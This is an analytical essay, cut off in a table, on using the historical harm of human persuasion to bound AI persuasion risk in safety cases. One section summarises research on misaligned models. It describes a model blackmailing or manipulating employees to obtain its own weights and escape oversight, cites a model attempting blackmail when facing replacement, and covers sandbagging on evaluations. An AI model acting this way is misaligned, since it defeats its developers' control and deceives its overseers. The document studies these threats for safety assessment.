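# Using the Harms of Human Persuasion to Bound the Severity of AI Influence in Safety Cases

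## What safety cases and inability arguments are, and how much harm counts as a catastrophe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies in nuclear power and aviation have written safety cases for decades, and researchers and AI developers are now working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Much of that work concerns models that could help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network, but a model can also do harm by persuading people. Human persuaders have convinced followers to commit massacres and investors to make ruinous investments. A developer might argue from this record that a model which can act only by persuading people could do no more harm than the worst human persuaders have done. To judge that argument, readers need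 to know what a safety case has to show and how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

### What a safety case has to show

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport showed that their systems were safe by following prescribed design rules. Critics complained that these rules gave companies little reason to study the safety of the system as a whole. The reviewer of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. A checklist of good practices is not enough, because the main claim is about an outcome. The paper divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives (what "safe enough" means), the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, meaning the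 conditions under which the safety case holds.

The developer writes the safety case. An independent third party, such as an auditor, typically reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker, which may be the company's board or a regulator. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommend that reviewers also read an opposing "risk case", as in a trial. They also recommend that auditors keep checking after deployment and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the argument.

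Safety cases are not settled practice for AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the debate as nascent. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any further frontier reinforcement-learning run, but its September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Buhl and colleagues concede that even in the older industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and some critics say they produce a false sense of assurance.

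In the version that Clymer and colleagues propose, the central claim is a probability. The developer argues that the chance of the AI system causing a catastrophe during a stated deployment window is below some tolerable level, for which they offer 0.1% as an example. Write H for the harm of the worst event that the system causes in the window, h* for the harm at which an event becomes a catastrophe, and p* for the tolerable probability. The claim is then:

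P(H ≥ h*) < p*

Someone has to choose h* and p* before the developer can begin the safety argument. Buhl and colleagues sketch a sample case in which risk becomes unacceptable when the probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches 10⁻⁷ per year. For a one-year deployment window, that tolerance is 10,000 times stricter than 0.1%.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for such a claim into four types. For a model that might talk its users into violence, an *inability* argument is that the model could not do so in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A *control* argument is that monitoring or other restrictions would stop the model, even if it might cause the harm without them. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the model will behave as intended even though it could cause the harm, which is hard to show when rare inputs can trigger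 behaviour that did not appear in testing. A *deference* argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems, once evaluators have reason to think it at least as reliable as that of human experts. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these types in that order as models become more powerful.

The argument from human precedent belongs with inability, since it claims a limit on what the model could do whatever it tried.

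### How an inability argument works

Clymer and colleagues give inability arguments a standard structure of six claims:

1. A red team (people whose job is to attack the system) has listed strategies by which users, or the model itself, could bring about an unacceptable outcome if nobody restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a model which fails them could not carry out those strategies.
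3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, further training aimed at these very tasks, for instance on demonstrations by people.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, during the deployment window.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and the models it stands in for.

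Clymer and colleagues single out the last claim as difficult. Users surround a model with other software, known as scaffolding, and a red team is unlikely to find the best arrangement for a given task. The sample case in Buhl and colleagues therefore includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and for a certain amount of further training. The developer must write a new case once the model has used up the buffer. OpenAI is warier about what tests can establish. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, whereas an inability argument needs an upper bound.

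None of the six claims measures how much harm would follow if the model succeeded. The size of the harm matters only in the term "unacceptable outcome", which the developer defines before testing begins. This works reasonably well for weapons, because if a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, nobody needs to estimate how many people the pathogen would have killed.

Persuasion is a matter of degree. Any model that writes fluent prose can persuade somebody of something, so it will pass most proxy tasks that test whether it can persuade at all, and claim 3 fails. The developer then has to argue that the model cannot persuade people strongly enough, or cannot persuade enough of them, for the harm to reach h*. The developer could use a harder proxy task, but someone must still show that a score on the task corresponds to a number of deaths. A bound on severity taken from history would remove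 the need for a proxy task. Either way, the argument depends on the value of h*.

### Severity thresholds in law and in company frameworks

Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as "large-scale devastation of a specified severity", without setting the severity themselves. They give billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples, and add that worse catastrophes should have lower tolerable probabilities. Buhl and colleagues set the figure at 1,000 deaths in their sample case. When they define catastrophic risk in general, their examples are tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental losses, and "significant adverse disruption to the social and political order".

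Legislators have set the bar much lower. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, share one definition of catastrophic risk, as Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, sets out. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

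- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be a crime if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Persuasion is not on the list, and it fits only partly under the second item. OpenAI, whose framework has to satisfy the Californian statute, lists the relevant crimes as murder, assault, extortion and theft. A model that cheated investors out of a billion dollars on its own initiative could plausibly qualify, because Californian law treats taking money by false pretences as a kind of theft. Incitement is harder to classify because a person does the killing, although a human instigator can be guilty of murder as an accomplice. If someone asks the model for the propaganda, that is human intervention, so the second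 item probably doesn't apply.

The exclusions Gluck lists narrow the definition further. They include information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, which would cover much ordinary propaganda, and lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in the value of equity does not count as loss of property, so if a model started a stock-market panic with a rumour, the fall in share prices would not count toward the $1 billion threshold. The "single incident" requirement also narrows the definition, because a campaign that causes scattered deaths over several years may never produce one incident with 50 victims.

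The statutes, by contrast, set a loose standard for causation, requiring only a material contribution to the harm. Gluck notes that New York dropped earlier language that required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which an AI system causes a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. A model that was one of many influences on a violent crowd could meet the statutory standard without meeting theirs.

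OpenAI uses two thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. This threshold follows the statutes, except that the statutes also count serious injuries toward the 50. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold. It covers "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI calls this older document the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

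That higher threshold may not last. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company still applied the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* placed a new model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, so version 2, from April 2025, appears to still be in force.

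Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to harm at "severe scale" but gives no number, so readers must decide what scale counts as severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the framework's third version.

OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" is tens of times higher than the Californian one in lives and hundreds of times higher in money. That difference is large enough to determine whether an argument about persuasion succeeds. Suppose a developer could prove that no model acting through persuasion alone would ever kill more than 1,000 people in one event. The proof would rule out severe harm from deaths under the *Preparedness Framework*, but not from grave injuries or financial losses. It would still allow an event with twenty times the number of deaths in the Californian definition. It could not rule out harm on a "severe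 scale" until Google DeepMind gave a figure for that term.

### How the frameworks class persuasion

Persuasion changes what people believe or do by offering reasons, information or appeals that they can weigh for themselves. Manipulation does so by bypassing their judgement, through deception, pressure or the exploitation of a weakness.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023, and dropped it in the second. Under the revised rules, a capability qualifies only if the danger from it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion could fail these criteria even if no one thought it harmless, because propaganda is old, tends to work slowly, and has effects on a country that are hard to predict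 from a laboratory score.

Thirteen months later, OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, under the name "harmful manipulation". It defines this as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and includes influence operations and election interference among its examples. Cyber offence, weapons and loss of control each have three risk tiers, along with OpenAI's estimates of how severe and how probable the harm would be. Manipulation has no tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". It also thinks that monitoring after deployment will often address these risks better than testing a model beforehand. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is a preference for control arguments over inability arguments.

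European rules probably explain the return. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as a specified systemic risk, so companies that sign the Code have to assess it. OpenAI wrote its new framework partly to serve as the public summary that goes with the Code. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation, using a critical capability level, the point at which a model's abilities could do severe harm without further safeguards. The company has marked this level as exploratory.

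The harms that OpenAI lists under manipulation are mostly harms to elections and public opinion, but its definition of systemic risk gives figures only for deaths and property damage. A rigged election may cause neither. The wording that Buhl and colleagues use would cover such an election because it includes disruption to the social and political order. But it gives no number, and a bound in deaths or dollars could not show that a model stays below that level of disruption.

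## The argument from human precedent and its premises

An inability argument about persuasion lacks a figure for how much harm would follow if the model succeeded, and a developer might hope to take that figure from history. No published safety case appears to do so. What follows is therefore a reconstruction, in the form that a developer would most plausibly defend:

1. The model can do harm only through the people it persuades, and only by what those people are able to do.
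2. Historians have recorded the harm that human persuaders brought about, and analysts have worked out correctly how much of it persuasion caused.
3. That record supports a limit on the harm of future persuasion, either a severity ceiling or a tail estimate.
4. The model persuades no better than the best human persuaders.
5. Analysts can correct the limit for the model's scale, since a model can talk to far more people than a human can.
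6. The corrected figure lies below the threshold for unacceptable harm.

If all six premises hold, the model either cannot cause a catastrophe or is unlikely enough to cause one.

### What a ceiling needs and what a tail estimate needs

A severity ceiling is an upper limit on the harm from any single event. If the ceiling lies below h*, the harm at which an event becomes a catastrophe, then the probability of a catastrophe is zero as long as the premises are true. All the remaining risk comes from the possibility that a premise is false. A developer who is 99% sure of each premise has to allow for a chance of up to 6% that at least one is false, which is sixty times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of a tolerable risk. A false premise need not lead to a catastrophe, so the real risk would be smaller, but the developer would have to show how much smaller.

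A tail estimate makes no claim that a maximum exists. It concerns persuasion-driven events, meaning harmful events that would probably not have happened, or would have been much smaller, had someone not persuaded others to act. Write N for the number of such events that the developer expects the model to cause during the deployment window, and S(h*) for the share of such events that reach h*. Then:

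P(H ≥ h*) ≤ N × S(h*)

Suppose one in 200 persuasion-driven events kills at least 1,000 people, and the developer expects the model to cause 0.1 such events in the window. The probability of a catastrophe is then at most 0.05%, which is within a tolerance of 0.1%.

Both versions use all six premises, but they ask different things of them.

| Premise | For a ceiling | For a tail estimate |
|---|---|---|
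| 1. Harm runs only through persuaded people | Must hold as it stands | Must hold as it stands |
| 2. The record is known and correctly attributed | The worst events need correct figures; smaller ones may be missing | Analysts need a fair sample of all events above some size |
| 3. The record supports a limit | Someone must explain why nothing worse could happen | Someone must fit a curve that continues beyond the largest event so far |
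| 4. The model stays within the human range | It must be no better than the best human | Its results must be spread much as those of human persuaders are |
| 5. Analysts can correct for scale | They correct the size of one event | They correct the size of events and their number |
| 6. The figure is low enough | The ceiling must lie below h* | The probability of reaching h* must lie below the tolerable level |

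Premise 4, in the fourth row, is easy to get wrong. Most human persuaders achieve little and a few achieve a great deal, and the historical record reflects that mixture. If every copy of a model persuaded as well as the best human, premise 4 would still be true as worded, and a ceiling on severity based on that record might still hold. But an estimate of the tail would be too low, because large events would be more common than they were when most persuaders were mediocre.

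A ceiling is weakest in the third row, because a developer who wants one has to argue about what could happen, and a list of past events doesn't show that.

### Why a developer would want either

Testing the model directly might seem simpler than arguing from human precedent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants. Google DeepMind researchers designed the studies so that most participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal.

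The studies compared these conversations with static information cards. Such a test cannot produce a death toll because researchers may not cause real harm to participants, so the team measured changes of belief and small commitments, such as signing a petition or giving money. Results from finance did not predict results from health or public policy, and results from one country did not carry over to another. The model also talked with one person at a time, so the studies only partly address the manipulation of groups. Akbulut and colleagues treat mild harm in the laboratory as an indicator, because slight harm to many individuals may add up to serious harm to a society, but a developer would still have to estimate deaths from measures such as signed petitions.

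The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, gives developers a further reason to look for a number. It commits signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, and lists historical incident data among the information they may gather to do so. A bound from human precedent would fit that task well.

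However, the Code does not let companies replace testing with historical evidence. For harmful manipulation, they must define their risk tiers by what the model can do, and may use estimates of harm only as a supplement. They must also leave a safety margin for errors and later gains in capability, so premise 6 requires a figure well below the threshold. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a note from the CADE project, describes a meeting where the Code's signatories were still discussing how to define realistic manipulation scenarios for testing.

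### When one persuaded person holds dangerous means

Premise 1 covers harm that persuaded people do to themselves, such as investing their savings in a fraud, as well as harm they do to others. It does not cover a model that writes malicious code or teaches a willing user to make a weapon, so the developer needs separate arguments for those dangers. The arguments can interact, because a persuaded person's abilities include whatever the model helps them do. If a model can recruit an attacker and then instruct them, evaluators have to test its instructions on people who are as committed as its recruits would be.

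Even without such help, people differ enormously in the harm they can do. If mᵢ is the most harm that person i could do with the means at hand, then the harm of an event is at most the sum of mᵢ over everyone the model persuades. Historical cases bound that sum only for people with the kinds of means that past followers had.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model urges a thousand followers to kill, and none of them has any special means of doing so. Each has a 10% chance of acting, and each who acts kills one person, so the expected toll is 100 deaths. Now suppose the model instead talks to one official with authority over a nuclear weapon or a pathogen laboratory. The official has a 0.1% chance of giving in, which would kill 100,000 people, so the expected toll is again 100 deaths.

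The two cases differ in the chance of a catastrophe. With h* at 1,000 deaths, the followers reach the threshold only if every one of them acts, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ if they decide independently. People in real crowds copy one another, so their decisions are not independent, but reaching the threshold would still take a thousand people willing to kill. The official reaches it alone, with a probability of 0.1%. That uses up the entire tolerance in Clymer and colleagues' example, and one such conversation a year would exceed the stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁷ by a factor of 10,000.

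An institution can require a second person to agree. If each of two officials has a 0.1% chance of giving in, and they decide independently, the chance that both do is one in a million. But the model may be talking to both of them. If the first official's consent makes the second 10% likely to give in, the chance that both do rises to one in 10,000. The requirement, which protects well against one corrupt insider, is therefore weaker against a persuader who can reach everyone involved.

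An assessor who follows the Code would have to consider the official's case. The European Commission defines harmful manipulation as targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It also treats the ability of a small number of actors to cause disproportionate harm as a sign of systemic risk.

Human persuaders have reached powerful people before, and advisers have talked rulers into wars. A defender of the argument could point to these cases, but they help the developer very little. Including such wars in the record raises the ceiling to millions of deaths, far above any threshold in use, and if analysts leave them out, the ceiling no longer applies to a model that talks to officials.

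Followers can also gain means they lacked when they were persuaded. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on an online forum, treats Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte as a lower bound on what a superintelligent AI could do through human proxies. Lenin's followers did not control a state until they seized power, and under Stalin that state built nuclear weapons. The essay considers the objection that societies notice manipulation and resist it, and that those who took power were lucky. It replies that an AI could support many proxies at once and focus on those who made progress.

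The essay offers no data on how often that would work, and its own example of Lenin is partly counterevidence, because he failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity. A seizure of power would seldom be completed within a one-year deployment window, so a short window reduces this danger. People the model has already persuaded may keep acting after the window closes, though.

### When persuasion releases a different hazard

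A persuaded person can also set off harm that no longer depends on persuasion. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* how this might happen inside an AI company. They expect companies to use new models internally first, where the models talk to employees during ordinary work. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal contrary to those of its developers or users, might find compromising information about an employee and use it for blackmail. It might also offer a bribe, or sincerely convince someone that it deserves moral consideration and ought to be free.

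A slower attack could begin with the model doing useful safety research. After earning the researchers' trust, it requests wider access to speed up the work, and eventually its own weights, supposedly for a safety evaluation. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Once the weights reach an outside server, the company can no longer monitor or restrict that copy.

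From there the model could copy itself across the internet, gather resources, and pursue bioweapons or cyberattacks. The employee is the only person the model had to persuade, and the employee hasn't killed anyone. Premise 1 holds until the weights leave the company and fails afterwards. The history of human persuasion sets no limit on what follows, because no human persuader could do anything comparable. A prisoner who persuades a guard to unlock the door can't then make copies of himself, as an escaped model could on every computer available to it.

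A smaller concession could also make the premise false. If a model can only talk, and an employee gives it the ability to run code or move money, it no longer depends on persuading people.

There was little direct evidence for the whole route when Dassanayake and colleagues wrote. They thought 2025 models probably could not carry out an advanced manipulation attack, and they noted that nobody had tested models on manipulating people towards goals such as stealing weights or disabling oversight. They cite simulations in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of the scenarios where it faced replacement. That result shows the model was willing to try, but not whether real employees would comply. Assessors today cannot rely on the 2025 judgement for reassurance, because newer models need to be tested themselves.

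The safety case that Dassanayake and colleagues propose does not need a bound on severity. Its top-level claim is that the probability of the model exfiltrating its own weights is sufficiently low, for example at most 10⁻⁶ per year. The developer supports this claim with separate arguments that the model will not exfiltrate its weights through a cyberattack or through manipulation. Because losing the weights is itself the unacceptable outcome, the developer does not have to estimate how many people would die as a result.

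For the part about manipulation, the developer can test the model on a set of manipulation tasks. The example criterion is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Even if the model never succeeds, reaching that confidence takes about 4,600 independent attempts per task, because 0.999 to the power of 4,603 is just under 1%. With a new participant for each attempt, the 10,101 people in Akbulut and colleagues' studies would be enough for two tasks.

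Even if a model passed, that would not establish the top-level claim. A model that succeeds in 0.1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. To keep the chance of success within one in a million per year, it could make only one attempt every thousand years. Dassanayake and colleagues offer the 0.1% and one-in-a-million figures only as examples, and a model that passes may have a true success rate far below 0.1%. Still, a developer who used these figures would need evidence of a much lower rate, or further arguments that the model would rarely try or that monitoring would stop it.

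The model might also fail the test on purpose (sandbagging). Dassanayake and colleagues find this especially worrying here because deceiving an evaluator is itself a form of manipulation. Evaluators can check for sandbagging by adding random noise to the model's weights. A weak model should gradually get worse, while a model that is hiding an ability may at first improve, because the noise disrupts the hiding before it damages the ability. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that no current method gives complete assurance.

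Their argument is therefore hard to complete, but it addresses the right event. A bound from human precedent would cover the harm that persuaded employees could do themselves, which is almost irrelevant in this case.

### Limiting the claim to people without such means

A developer can answer both objections by narrowing the claim. The safety case would then cover only deployments where the people the model reaches have no access to weapons of mass destruction or critical systems, and no power to release the model. A shop's customer-service assistant might qualify. The Code already lists restricting access to vetted users as an example of a safety mitigation.

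This restriction turns the inability argument into a control argument, because safety now depends on whom the developer lets the model reach. A developer who releases a model openly gives up control over whom it reaches, and so cannot use this version of the claim.

Control arguments also assume that the model's weights are secure, but a manipulated employee could compromise them. The people a model reaches nearly always include the developer's own staff. Before relying on the restriction, the developer has to rule out the loss of the weights with another argument, such as the one Dassanayake and colleagues propose.

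Screening the public would be difficult too. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and one in a million of them could use their position to kill thousands of people. Screening that catches 99% of these 100 people would still miss one. Officials can also use a consumer app at home, and users can lie about their jobs. A user persuaded by the model may then persuade a sister who works in a laboratory, so the restriction would have to cover people the model reaches indirectly.

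The restriction also excludes valuable customers such as governments, biology laboratories and AI companies, which have many uses for capable models. A developer who wanted to serve them would need a second safety case without the historical bound. A deployment that reaches only a few dozen people hardly needs the bound, because the developer can add up what each of them could do. The argument is most useful between these cases, for services that reach many people who have ordinary resources, but the users of those services are the hardest to screen.

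In return, the developer gets a lower ceiling on severity. If no user commands an army or a government, analysts can fairly exclude past events in which the persuaded people commanded one. They would then compare the model only with persuaders whose followers had ordinary means, such as crowds that killed with whatever weapons they had and investors who lost their own savings.

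## Which historical events count and what they cost

An analyst who excludes cases where the followers commanded an army or a government must also decide whether to exclude cases where the persuader had soldiers, money or an office. A village preacher and a president with a radio station are very different comparisons for an AI model, and the historical maximum depends heavily on which of them the analyst includes.

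### Three inclusion rules

The three rules below run from strict to loose. Each looser rule keeps all the events that a stricter one admits and adds more.

- Narrow rule: neither the persuader nor the people they persuade have an army, a state or a fortune.
- Middle rule: the persuader starts with none of these but gains them by persuading people.
- Broad rule: the persuader, or somebody they persuade, already has such means at the start.

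A developer would want the narrow rule for a model that talks to ordinary users through a consumer service. The middle rule is needed if the model's followers might have time to gain power, as Lenin's did. If a government uses the model to speak for it, only the broad rule fits, because the persuader has state backing from the start, even if its audience is ordinary users.

The narrow rule is hard to apply strictly because successful persuaders also acquire property. ABC News' *The church was named Good News* reports that Paul Mackenzie, whose followers starved to death in Kenya's Shakahola forest, had leased 800 acres there and charged members small sums for plots. The Uganda Human Rights Commission's *The Kanungu Massacre* (2002) records that the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, a Ugandan sect, kept more than 60 cattle and two shops. Jim Jones, who led the Peoples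 Temple at Jonestown in Guyana, had armed followers. None of the three could have killed hundreds of people with these assets alone, so keeping them under the narrow rule is reasonable. A stricter analyst would move all three to the middle rule.

One alleged event might count even under that stricter reading. Kenyan prosecutors accuse Mackenzie of arranging at least 52 more deaths in 2025 at Kwa Binzaro, four kilometres from Shakahola, through assistants who spread his teachings by phone and in meetings, as KBC's *The fatal fast* reports. He was in a maximum-security prison at the time, according to The Standard's *Makenzi faces fresh manslaughter case for 28 people at Kwa Binzaro*, which describes police testimony about only 28 bodies. He has pleaded not guilty. If the prosecution is right, this is the closest human parallel to a model that can only talk, because he could act only through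 people who listened to him. But his co-accused allegedly organised the victims' travel, so he would have depended on helpers he had already won over in person.

The middle rule is the fair one for financial cases. Under the narrow rule, a fraudster who takes a billion dollars from investors no longer counts as a persuader without a fortune, because the fraud has provided one. A developer who applied that rule literally would get a very low ceiling on financial harm, but only because the rule excludes every large fraud by definition.

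### Counting the dead

The deaths at Jonestown are the best documented. *The Assassination of Representative Leo J. Ryan and the Jonestown, Guyana Tragedy* (Berdes, Spalatin and Smeeton, 1979), a staff report to a US House of Representatives committee, puts the toll of the mass suicide and murder on 18 November 1978 at 909, including Jones. Gunmen from the Temple also killed five people at a nearby airstrip, and police found four more dead at the Temple's house in the capital, bringing the total to 918.

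The death toll in Uganda is much less certain. On 17 March 2000, more than 500 members of the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God burned to death at Kanungu in a fire their leaders had planned. Searchers then exhumed 444 bodies at four other houses the sect had used (153, 155, 81 and 55). The Uganda Human Rights Commission gives a total of about 1,000 and thinks the count could have been higher if the government had not suspended the exhumations.

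The number who died in the fire is the least certain part of that sum. WWRN's *Ugandan human rights group issues report on the deaths* gives at least 330, which would lower the total to 774, though police thought the fire had reduced many other bodies to ash. Twenty-five years later, Bukedde's *Kanungu Masaacre* cites reports that put the fire's toll between 500 and 1,000, and the upper figure would raise the total to 1,444.

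Sources give different death tolls for Shakahola too. A Kenyan Senate committee set out to investigate "more than 95 deaths". By October 2023 it had recorded 428 exhumed bodies and one death in custody, and later exhumations raised the number of bodies to 446, according to allAfrica's *Three Years On From Kenya's Shakahola Cult Murders, Families Still Seek Closure* (2026). Kenya's national human rights commission documented 448 deaths, according to allAfrica's *Mackenzie, 30 Co-Accused Arrive At Mombasa High Court Ahead of Verdict* (2026).

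Kenyan courts have convicted Mackenzie over fewer deaths, 191 as murder and 123 as manslaughter, for a total of 314. A court acquitted him on a further 115 counts, according to IBTimes UK's *Kenyan 'Doomsday' Cult Leader Guilty of 191 Murders Convicted Over 123 More*. Both sides plan to challenge the latest judgment. Proof was difficult because 86 of the 238 victims in the manslaughter case were skeletons from which nobody could establish a cause of death, while 129 had starved, as PressAfrik's *Massacre de Shakahola au Kenya* (2026) reports. The convictions therefore give a minimum, and 446 is the better figure for the size of the event, with hundreds of people still missing.

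Shakahola fairly clearly belongs on the list. The magistrate in the manslaughter case found that Mackenzie "gave the directions to fast to death" and set the order in which people were to die, according to allAfrica's *Kenyan Starvation Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026). But many of the dead were never persuaded. Pulse Kenya's *Shakahola Massacre Ruling* reports that the murder case concerned 190 children and one adult, and that the judge rejected the defence that the children had fasted voluntarily. At the three Ugandan houses where investigators counted children separately from adults, 149 of the 363 bodies were children's.

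These children belong in the death toll because they would probably have lived if nobody had persuaded the adults around them. A persuader can therefore cause the deaths of more people than they convince, so estimating how many users a model could persuade is not enough to estimate how many people could die.

Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with its own money and chemists, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a page by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA), puts the injured at more than 5,800, while UPI (2010) reported a police figure of 6,252.

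The agency counted people who received state benefits, but some victims never applied. A news story reposted by the Cult Education Institute gives a police tally of 6,583 victims across eight Aum crimes, of whom 424 declined to claim benefits and 75 could not be found. The sect killed 27 people over its history, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

The subway attack killed far fewer than 50 people, but the Californian and New York statutes also count serious injuries. The attack would pass their threshold if 38 people, or about one in 165 of those on the police list, were seriously injured. We cannot tell whether it would meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, because the police list includes injuries of every degree.

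For the other four deadly events, the totals are estimates by historians, demographers and official inquiries.

In 1856, in what is now South Africa, a Xhosa girl named Nongqawuse prophesied that the dead would rise if her people killed their cattle and stopped planting. King Sarhili endorsed the prophecy, and most cattle owners obeyed. The historian J. B. Peires estimates in *The Dead Will Arise* (1989) that about 40,000 people starved. In British Kaffraria, one of the affected territories, the population recorded by the colonial census fell by about 79,000 over two years, but that includes people who left in search of food.

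Hong Xiuquan, a failed candidate for the Chinese civil service, came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus and gathered followers who became the Taiping army. Stephen Platt, in *Autumn in the Heavenly Kingdom* (2012), puts the death toll of the civil war of 1850–64 at 20 million or more, while the Chinese demographer Cao Shuji puts the loss of population above 70 million. The estimates differ so widely because nobody took a reliable census before or after the war.

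During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, officials and a radio station urged Hutu to kill their Tutsi neighbours. The United Nations' independent inquiry of 1999 put the death toll at about 800,000. Alison Des Forges of Human Rights Watch estimated at least half a million deaths. A later count by the Rwandan government found more than a million, but it included killings from 1990 onwards.

In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki took up the views of dissidents who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and his government delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. The economist Nicoli Nattrass estimated 343,000 for 1999 to 2007. The case also shows why the broad rule has to cover powerful listeners as well as powerful speakers. The dissidents did not control a state, so a rule that covered only powerful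 speakers would count their argument as persuasion by people without means.

### Measuring financial loss

Analysts can measure the loss from Bernard Madoff's fraud in at least three ways. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed balances of about $65 billion, most of it profit he had made up. The court-appointed trustee estimated the principal, meaning the money clients had paid in and not taken out, at between $17 billion and $20 billion. The trustee has since recovered more than $14 billion, which leaves less than $6 billion of principal lost. An analyst could defend any of the three figures for some purpose, and the largest is more than ten times the smallest.

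Principal lost, before any recoveries, is the best measure of severity. Nobody ever owned the invented profits, though clients who planned their retirement around them suffered real harm. Recoveries arrive years later, depend on the courts, and come largely from other investors. The trustee and prosecutors obtained $7.2 billion from the estate of one investor, Jeffry Picower, who had withdrawn far more than he put in.

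Much of what fraud victims lose is therefore transferred to other people. OneCoin, a cryptocurrency with no working blockchain, took more than $4 billion from investors, according to the US Department of Justice, and most of that money went to promoters and organisers who spent or hid it. Members of the Ugandan sect sold cows worth about 300,000 shillings for 100,000 or less, according to the Uganda Human Rights Commission, and the sect's rules required them to hand over the proceeds. A member who sold a cow for 100,000 shillings lost its full value of about 300,000, but that value passed to others, with about 200,000 going to the buyer and 100,000 to the sect.

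In Peires's account, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, destroying that wealth, whereas OneCoin mostly transferred wealth from its victims to others. An economist measuring how much poorer a country had become would therefore count the cattle and leave out most of the OneCoin losses. The statutes refer to "damage to or loss of property", which describes harm to the victim, so transfers should count when the comparison is with a legal threshold. A fraud that takes small sums from millions of people over several years may still not qualify as a single incident.

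Market falls need different treatment because prices can recover. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the companies in the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in market value, according to Reuters. Prices recovered within minutes. Some traders who sold at the bottom lost money to those who bought from them, but the lasting loss to investors as a whole was close to zero. The fall would not count under the statutes anyway. The hackers had also broken into an account and relied on a news agency's reputation, so the case is only partly one of persuasion.

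Albania's pyramid schemes owed investors about $1.2 billion when they collapsed in 1996–97, according to the IMF economist Christopher Jarvis in *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (2000). This is the smallest dollar amount among the frauds considered here, but it was nearly half of Albania's annual output. The same share of American output today would be around $15 trillion. About two-thirds of Albania's population had invested. Riots followed the collapse, the government lost control of much of the country, and some 2,000 people died. A threshold in fixed dollars would rank this event below OneCoin, even though no government fell after OneCoin.

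### The record beside the thresholds

| Event | Date | Deaths or loss | Range of estimates | Source | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonestown, Guyana | 1978 | 918 deaths | 909 at the settlement itself | Berdes and colleagues | Narrow, middle, broad |
| Ten Commandments movement, Uganda | 2000 | About 1,000 deaths | 774 to 1,444 | Uganda Human Rights Commission; WWRN; Bukedde | Narrow, middle, broad |
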